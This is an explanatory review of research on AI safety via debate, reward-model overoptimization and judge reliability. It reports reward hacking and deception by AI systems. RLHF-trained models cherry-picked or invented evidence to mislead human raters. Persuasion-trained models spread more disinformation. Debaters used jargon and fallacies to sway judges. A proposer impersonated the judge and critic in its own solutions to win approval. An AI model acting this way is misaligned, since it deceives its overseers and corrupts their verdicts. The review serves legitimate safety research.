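One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. With n between 100 and 1,000, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored well below average. With n = 30,000, its top answer was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model also scored slightly above the sponge. Single questions are noisier than the averages, but this one is a reminder that the gold model is also an imperfect judge.

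A developer can push the peak further out with a better judge. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The penalty for moving away from the original model helped less. In these experiments, it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the curve, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings. If a developer divides the run into k stretches of equal distance and trains a new judge for each, the final quality should increase by b d ln k, provided that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. They expect this to fail when k gets large.

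Stronger debaters may not drift from the truth sooner than weaker ones. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between approval and gold score. They compared only two sizes, however, and both models were weak by present standards. They attribute the decline in gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

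### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape in methods that adjust the policy directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences served as the measure of true quality. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Longer answers were part of the problem, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

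Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. In the first part, early gains grow like the square root of KL because the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, and the KL of best-of-n is roughly ln n. The second part sets a ceiling because M comparisons contain limited information about which replies are good. Once K passes about ln(pM), further optimization can't improve true quality and may reduce it.

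The study tested the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selection from up to 8,192 replies. Peak quality closely followed the square root of ln M. In most settings a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. Noise that changed a third of the labels loosened the fit a little but left the shape the same, which agrees with the earlier findings on random errors. The study used no human judgements and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

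In the 2018 design for debate, M would be the number of debates that people judge to train the reward predictor. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. A developer with few human verdicts should therefore stop optimizing early, and collecting more verdicts raises that limit only slowly.

### Persuading people when nobody answers back

These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between what people approve and what is true, which the experiments leave out. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard method of training a policy against a reward model built from people's ratings.

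One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The team trained both with RLHF. For the passage questions, it used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. People then rated outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. The 35 people who rated the passage answers had three minutes for each, while ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more for being right and didn't know which version of the model they were rating.

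| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, the raters were wrong more often than right. According to their comments, the trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence and built arguments that were consistent but false. Its programs became harder to read, and even incorrect ones passed the tests that the raters wrote.

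The programming result is partly due to the study's design. A pilot study had shown that raters usually write two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched human ratings almost as well as two people's ratings matched each other. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. If such a model can't get better at the task, it can only increase its reward through persuasion, as with Judge Y's unanswerable questions. A stronger model might have improved at both the task and persuasion. The raters also had little time, but so do many people who judge AI output for a living.

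Wen's models argued alone, a setup that debate experiments often use as a baseline. Adding a competitor isn't enough to change the result if the competitor can't reply. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Training reinforced the message most of them preferred. In one of the two training methods, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stick to the facts.

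The largest effect was in social media posts by the Qwen model. The trained version won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained one, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, a news story reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post said 80. The trained Llama model's campaign messages won 54.9% of comparisons, and disinformation in them rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 out of 925 cases.

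Misleading content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm that El and Zou examined. The harms remained rare in absolute terms, except for populist rhetoric, which was common from the start. The link between winning and misleading was loose. Llama's social media posts won 52.4% of comparisons while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, and one version of Qwen gained practically nothing in sales but still misrepresented products more often. The abstract makes the link look closer, partly because it pairs gains and harms from different training runs.

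The simulated customers saw only the two pitches. When the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, no customer could check the claim, and the rival pitch couldn't include a rebuttal.

### A case where optimizing for persuasion helped

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage in rewarding persuasion. Its debaters argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge, another language model, couldn't see. The researchers evolved the debaters' prompts without changing the models' weights. The researchers started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), flattery and other appeals to sympathy, and deception ("You invent data"). In each generation, the prompts competed in a tournament,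 the researchers discarded the worse half, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. In one family, the control, the worst prompts survived instead.

The team ran this process with two different goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt scored by winning debates, and it had to argue both the right and the wrong side. Under the truth goal, two prompts earned a shared score when the judge chose the right answer. After 20 generations, the judge's accuracy dropped less from training questions to new ones under the persuasion goal in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.94%. Accuracy on the new questions was often as good as under the truth goal or better. In one condition, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure includes the family of prompts evolved to argue badly, which probably raises it.

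This is good evidence that rewarding persuasion doesn't always damage truth, even over 20 generations with the same judge, but it doesn't show that a judge's approval is a better target than truth. The training sets contained 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions, and a prompt can easily succeed on three questions by chance. Gao and colleagues note that such overfitting is itself a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on the training questions as the proxy. So the experiment compares two imperfect proxies, and in many conditions one of them was based on very few questions. More questions should improve the truth goal but wouldn't remove a judge's bias. The truth goal did come out slightly ahead with the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, but with the 7-billion-parameter model persuasion kept its advantage at every training set size.

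The studies also measured different things. Wen and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers from a model that argued alone. Reedi and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy when two copies of the same debater argued for opposite answers. A more persuasive prompt helps the copy that defends the right answer too, so the judge can become more accurate even though the other copy uses the same prompt to defend the wrong one.

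The amount of optimization may also matter. In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimizing for a judge's approval improves true quality up to a peak and reduces it afterwards, so a single judge can produce both results. Changing a prompt probably gives a debater less room to exploit a judge than changing billions of weights does, so Reedi's debaters may not have reached the peak. In the one run whose progress the team describes in detail, rational prompts led for most of the time, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations of one run are weak evidence of a turning point. The team advises against using persuasion as the only goal because it can encourage deception.

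A longer experiment could settle much of this. It would train the weights of one model against one judge in two separate runs, one with an opponent that can reply and one without, using enough questions to make overfitting unlikely. At regular intervals, the experimenters would record the judge's approval, the judge's accuracy and the share of correct answers on new questions. If the findings differ because of optimization pressure, accuracy should eventually fall in both runs. If they differ because of the opponent, it should fall only when the debater argues alone.

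## Whether an opponent prevents the drift

In El and Zou's experiment, the two sales pitches couldn't answer each other. Debaters can, and the case for debate depends on how much difference that makes. The argument has four premises:

1. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
2. The opponent gains by exposing tricks as well as factual errors.
3. The judge takes notice when the opponent exposes something.
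4. Training brings the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game, where neither could do better with a different policy.

If all four premises are true, a debater who misleads the judge will usually lose to an opponent who points this out, so optimizing for verdicts favours truth. Irving and colleagues call the first premise their central claim. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Buhl and colleagues list similar requirements: good human input, a way to deal with arguments too tangled to check, and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

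### Skill and the truth advantage

Suppose one debater defends the right answer about a bridge design and the other defends a wrong one. A simple model of the verdict is

ln [P / (1 − P)] = t + s₁ − s₂

P is the probability that the true side wins, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is zero when the chances are even. The truth advantage t is what a debater gains from being right when both debaters are equally skilled. s₁ is the persuasive skill of the debater on the true side, and s₂ is that of the debater on the false side.

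With t = 1 and equal skill, the true side wins 73% of debates. If the debater on the false side learns a trick worth 0.8, such as burying the judge in engineering jargon, the true side wins only 55%. Once both debaters know the trick, their skills cancel and the true side wins 73% again. Self-play automatically gives both debaters the trick because one policy argues both sides.

But jargon takes up space. Suppose that each debater who uses it leaves less room for facts about the cables and so lowers t by 0.4. The true side's chances of winning are then:

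| | False side argues plainly | False side uses jargon |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 73% | 45% |
| True side uses jargon | 80% | 55% |

Each debater wins more often by using jargon, whatever the other does, so both use it. As a result, t falls to 0.2, and the true side wins only 55% of debates even though the debaters are equally skilled. J, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, drops from 0.46 to 0.10. Training still favours right answers, but less than a quarter as strongly. If t fell below zero, training would favour wrong answers.

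These numbers are invented, but they show that the truth advantage can shrink as debaters improve, even if the opponent is as skilled as the liar. To prevent this, the opponent has to make the liar lose more than it gains by using tricks.

### Lies that an opponent can answer

Irving and colleagues used a game to try out the idea that the liar has the harder task in a debate. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the players disagree about a single pixel and the honest player reveals it. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though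 they ran no formal experiment.

An experiment with handwritten digits measured the effect. A small image classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. In those games, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

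The judge stayed fixed while the players searched for good moves, so this was also a small test of optimization against a frozen judge. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits. In the debates, the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. Opponents prevented most of the judge's errors, and liars won with claims that their opponents couldn't refute.

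Debates in ordinary language were harder for the honest side. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that breakdown. The debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

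In response, Barnes and colleagues made each round concentrate on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that moment. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copies can't communicate, so a debater who hasn't settled the details of a false story will probably give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge. The team reported that this seemed to help in practice. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes per debate.

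Early experiments with language models as debaters were more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. In terms of the model above, t rose with skill. But the advantage may depend on the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues review later experiments and conclude that without such a text, debate doesn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

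In most of these experiments, "lying" means defending the answer that the experimenters marked as wrong. A debater who believes that answer may defend it as well as anyone. To address this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what the debaters believed in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four language models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the first premise. However, another model that compared arguments directly rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance.

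These questions had no agreed answers, so the study could test whether models argue better for what they believe, but not whether they argue better for what is true. The debaters were ordinary chatbots with no training in winning debates. Developers train such models to be honest, which may be why they argue less persuasively against their beliefs. If so, debate training could remove this handicap, because it rewards the model for winning from either side.

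### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it came up in their tests with human debaters.

The standard example is a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the number isn't prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't give the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The liar claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. The honest debater picks a range to challenge, the liar divides it into ten smaller ranges, and they repeat this. If the honest debater has to guess in each of six rounds, it finds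 the false claim in one debate in a million. In the same way, someone could defend an unsafe bridge with a load calculation of ten thousand lines.

A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw lets the liar win, but one who rejects all such arguments also prevents honest debaters from using long arguments. Barnes has suggested that the problem may be limited, because the liar has to spread the possible error over many small claims. Spreading it is easy with prime numbers but may often be difficult elsewhere, and debaters may be able to tell when it is.

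Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game in which the honest opponent can win without finding the flaw. It works like this:

1. The prover states an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further.
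4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that is left.

The prover gains only if it correctly says whether the estimator's estimate is too high or too low, and its gain is proportional to the error. In every round before the last, the game measures that error by comparing the estimate for a claim with what the estimates for its subclaims imply.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can win by giving each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't have the factor's location either, so it will usually pick a range without a factor. The estimate for that range is too low by only ten percentage points, so the prover gains little. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

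But the estimator could also use doubt to defeat good arguments, by doubting every subclaim a little. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is then at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A ten-step argument in which every step has to be right has a ρ of 10, because a 2% doubt about each step can add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

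With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim earns an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any estimator. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of right answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover who is often wrong therefore earns less than one who is nearly always right. ρ also determines how quickly training can work. With three levels and ρ = 4, the developer needs on the order of 64 debates before the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the opponent picked one of ten subclaims at random at each level, the developer would need about 1,000.

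The result has several limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their construction requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can run it. They leave finding the estimator to ordinary training. The computing power in their guarantee also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. A true argument also loses if the prover can't find a stable version of it, which may rule out many mathematical proofs. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, which three of the authors corrected in the July 2026 version.

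Prover-estimator debate also relies on the person in the last round, because its proof treats human judgement as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an open problem. A dishonest debater no longer benefits from a flaw that neither debater can find, but still benefits from a small claim that people reliably get wrong.

### Whether exposing a trick pays

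Irving and colleagues rely on the zero-sum reward even when a debater tries to manipulate the judge psychologically, because its opponent can win by pointing out the attempt. They would also keep statements short, so that such manipulation would take several turns and the opponent could interrupt it. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its text. A debater could then easily detect an intentional lie, though it would still have to persuade the judge.

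However, debaters are rewarded for winning, and exposing an opponent's trick is only one way to win. A debater can also copy the trick, as in the jargon example, or ignore it and talk about something else. Which of these earns the most reward depends on what happens to a debater caught using a trick.

With t = 1 again, and ignoring the effect of jargon on space, a debater on the false side wins 27% of the time without the trick and 45% with it. Suppose that when the opponent exposes the trick and the judge accepts this, the liar loses 0.8 in log-odds instead of gaining it, and wins only 14% of the time. The trick then raises the liar's overall win rate unless the judge accepts the exposure in at least 59% of debates. If exposure merely cancels the trick's effect, the liar is back at 27% and has lost nothing by trying. So the judge has to penalize tricks, not just see through them. Irving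 and colleagues also propose that judges punish misleading behaviour that the other debater reveals, even if the result then doesn't answer the original question.

If a judge penalizes every debater who seems to use tricks, debaters have an incentive to make false accusations. A debater can win by calling an honest opponent's careful explanation an attempt to confuse people. Whether this works depends on how well the judge can tell real tricks from invented ones.

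When only the verdict counts, a losing debater also has a reason to gamble, because anything that makes the result less predictable helps them. They might search for an overlooked argument, which is useful, or make a misleading claim that might work. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, so that debaters would no longer benefit from a gamble that lowers their average score.

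The opponent may also prefer to please the judge. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who probably disagreed with them. They tended to choose the side the judge would like rather than the one they believed. In the 2018 game, both debaters may give the same answer, so if both try to please a mistaken judge, they would both defend the mistake and neither would point it out. Training should eventually reward a debater who does point it out, but only if the judge is willing to consider the correction.

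### Whether judges listen

Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A debater can start with a popular falsehood, and to refute it the opponent may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In a 2026 paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also describe confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports existing beliefs, as a challenge for human supervision of AI. In the theory, debate works for judges above some threshold of competence, but it is unclear whether people are above it.

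Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true and a false statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main experiment, debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, where a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked questions, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

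This is direct evidence that an opponent can help people correct themselves. It is less clear whether they learned something they could use elsewhere. When the final question was about a related subject, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their test found no statistically significant difference. And 57.6% is not much better than chance. Since the same model argued both sides, the result gives a rough estimate of 0.31 for the truth advantage, compared with 1 in the example above.

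Language models were less consistent as judges, which is a problem because models usually provide the verdicts in training. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed the debate, judges in the minority switched answers more often if they were right than if they were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when conditions are otherwise equal. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

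*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, tested whether deliberate tricks sway people who judge debates. Language models debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four tricks: needless detail, jargon, logical fallacies, or framing everything around its opening facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side. On average, the tricks shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

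The average trick was worth 0.37 in log-odds, which is less than half of the 0.8 in the invented example but slightly more than the truth advantage of 0.31 estimated above. With those two values, a liar with a trick would win just over half the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people, subjects and debaters.

The 8.6-point figure is probably too high for an average trick, because Liu and colleagues tried each debate on six language models and kept it only if the trick moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the other. Training would also select tricks that work, though, and from many more attempts. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick, so no debater ever answered one. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible to tricks, but it doesn't test whether an opponent could have protected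 them.

After giving their verdicts, 30% of people correctly named, without help, the side that had used a trick. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The right and wrong sides used tricks equally often, so a judge who ignored the tricks would choose the side that used one about half of the time. Noticing a trick therefore seems to have cancelled its effect without leading people to penalize the debater, which wouldn't be enough to deter a liar. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people may look for faults in a side after deciding against it. People who identified the side using the trick were hardly more accurate about the culprit than the rest, at 52% against 51%.

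The same study suggests that many judges could believe a debater who falsely accuses an opponent of using a trick. When neither side had used one, 49% of participants still reported biased behaviour in the debate, compared with 55% when one side had.

In one story, people judged more accurately when they relied on physical evidence. A guest had stolen a diamond necklace, and her pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. One side accused her, and the other accused a colonel whose suit had large pockets. Of the people who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 out of 34 were right, compared with 4 out of 16 who gave other reasons. Physical evidence made no such difference in a second story, but the first result fits the original hope that debate would lead judges to facts they can check.

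In all these experiments, the debaters had not been trained against the people who judged them. The results show weaknesses that debaters could learn to exploit in training, but not whether they would. Carro and colleagues do mention one training run in which debaters learned to hack a judge.

### Whether training finds the honest equilibrium

Even if honesty is the best policy in equilibrium, training has to reach that equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail. Both debaters become honest and good at finding flaws. Once neither lies, finding lies brings no reward, so they forget how to do it. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

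A small game shows how this happens. A proposer can be honest or lie, and a critic can check the answer or use its turn for something else. Suppose the proposer wins 50% of the time when it is honest, 80% when it lies and the critic doesn't check, and 20% when it lies and the critic does. The game is in equilibrium when the proposer never lies and the critic checks at least half of the answers. But if the proposer never lies, the critic does equally well without checking, so the rewards give it no reason to continue. If it checks fewer than half of the answers, the proposer wins more often by lying than by being honest.

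The result changes if checking an honest answer puts the critic at a disadvantage. Debates are short, so a critic who looks for a flaw that isn't there may waste its turn. If this raises an honest proposer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, then in the new equilibrium the critic checks three answers out of seven and the proposer lies in one out of seven. If lies become rarer than that, the critic does better by not checking, and if checks become rarer, the proposer gains more by lying. So training can come very close to equilibrium and still produce a policy that sometimes lies. The cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues introduced may help, because it takes place outside the main debate, so checking takes less away from the debate itself. The less a critic loses by checking an honest answer, the rarer lies are in equilibrium.

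Irving and colleagues point out that debaters with limited capacity may similarly behave as if they couldn't see the whole game, even though all the statements are public. A critic who can't tell at a glance whether an answer is right is in this position. A common way to prevent cycles is to keep earlier versions of the policy as opponents, so that the critic still faces liars. The first version of AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, trained with such a pool, while later versions did well without one. Irving and colleagues say that a pool isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary.

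Self-play equalizes the skill of the two copies of the policy, but not the roles they play. Having the last word may be an advantage. In the game with six pixels, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second speaker in their 2025 debates when the debaters took turns. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with people right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed order, so the stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

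A small, steady advantage for one role does little damage in training. Suppose the critic always has the last word, the last word is worth 0.5 in log-odds, and t = 1. A proposer with a right answer then wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, which would be a serious injustice to a litigant. But a proposer with a wrong answer also wins less often, 18% of the time instead of 27%. J therefore falls from 0.46 to 0.44, and the incentive to be right is almost as strong as before. If the last word were worth 3, J would be 0.10, because the critic would win nearly every debate whatever the answer.

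Developers can measure such an advantage and correct for it. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, or running two debates with the roles reversed and letting the judge compare them. A third option is to give the second debater extra points to make up for going later, as in Go. A sudden change in the advantage may also be a warning. If a debater starts to win every time it goes first, it may have found a way to manipulate the judge.

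Prover-estimator debate makes the roles unequal on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want training to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best response. They prove that in every such equilibrium the prover answers almost all questions correctly if it has stable arguments and knows the answers to its subclaims. To reach such an equilibrium, a developer would probably have to let the estimator catch up after every change in the prover. Kenton and colleagues instead update a single set of weights from both roles, and the proof doesn't cover that procedure.

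## What happened when models were trained on debate verdicts

Most debate experiments have prompted existing models to argue and measured how well the judge did. A few have also trained the debaters by rewarding them for winning, which directly tests whether an opponent prevents the drift from truth to persuasiveness. In one of these experiments, the judge remained about as reliable as before, while in another it rejected more and more right answers. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the teams measured different things.

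### Three yardsticks

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Proposal accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, regardless of the verdict. Critic honesty measures whether the critic believes its own objections.

Suppose the proposer correctly says that a bridge is safe, but the critic invents a crack and the judge believes the critic. The verdict is then wrong. If the bridge is instead unsafe for a different reason that the critic missed, the same invented crack leads the judge to the right verdict.

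A court needs judge accuracy above all, because the verdict binds the parties. A developer who keeps only the proposer's first answer will care more about proposal accuracy. The critic's honesty may still matter to that developer, even though the critiques are thrown away, because in self-play the same model plays both roles, and a habit of bluffing learned in one might carry over to the other.

Early projects focused on judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan reported on debate training at Anthropic in 2023, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael published a study in 2024. Both used two-choice questions about long texts. In the 2024 study, training the debaters to win made them more persuasive and also raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, an encouraging combination. But the experimenters had assigned the debaters' answers, half of them wrong, so the training couldn't make those answers any better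 or worse.

Judge accuracy can also mislead when proposal accuracy changes. A judge who accepts every answer, as Judge Y ended up doing, is right exactly as often as the proposer, though its verdicts contain no information. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Their formula counts the four combinations of right or wrong answer and acceptance or rejection, and it can be rewritten as

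MCC = J √[a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))]

Here a is proposal accuracy, q is the share of answers the judge accepts, and J is again the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If the judge accepts the same share of answers as are right (q = a), MCC equals J.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the most extensive of these experiments. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which had already learned from examples, on problems like those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run. The team had the correct answers but used them in the reward only in a comparison run, which showed how far the trained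 model could get with a perfect judge.

The baseline used the same eight-vote reward but no critic, so the judge saw only the proposer's solution.

| Source of the reward | Peak proposal accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The team estimates a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but concedes that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in setup. Three used different word limits for the critic, and the fourth used a different prompt.

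The larger difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while proposal accuracy fell, much as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. With a critic, accuracy peaked more slowly and then stayed there. This stability is more useful than two extra percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

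Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to stop the two roles from destabilizing each other, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. After the same number of steps, the debate proposer had probably changed less than the baseline proposer. A lower learning rate would delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing. But it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak or the different habits the two proposers acquired.

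The baseline proposer learned to declare its own solutions sound in comments written as if by the judge, or by a critic who didn't exist in that version of the game. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although the judge wasn't being trained. It had begun to repeat the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

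In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. Its solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", Bob being the critic, and ended with repeated lines about being rewarded. The judge accepted the answer, but it leaves out letter 9, which may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the choices gives the correct answer, 704.

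A critic rewarded with 1 − r would have had a strong incentive to mention letter 9. In the debate runs, the proposer didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. One of its solutions assumed that a sum of three numbers could be as low as about 3.62. The critic replied in a few sentences that at this value the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, so the three numbers could not all be real. The judge worked through the algebra at length, agreed, and rejected the answer.

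The experiment also provides some evidence about the cycles that worried Irving and colleagues, in which critics forget how to catch lies once lies become rare. The team played proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and critics for the first 25%, after which the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. The test compared only neighbouring versions within one run, so it could have missed a slower cycle.

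Two other attempts to protect the judge failed. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it did in the ordinary baseline, which fits El and Zou's finding that a competitor who can't reply offers little protection. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder.

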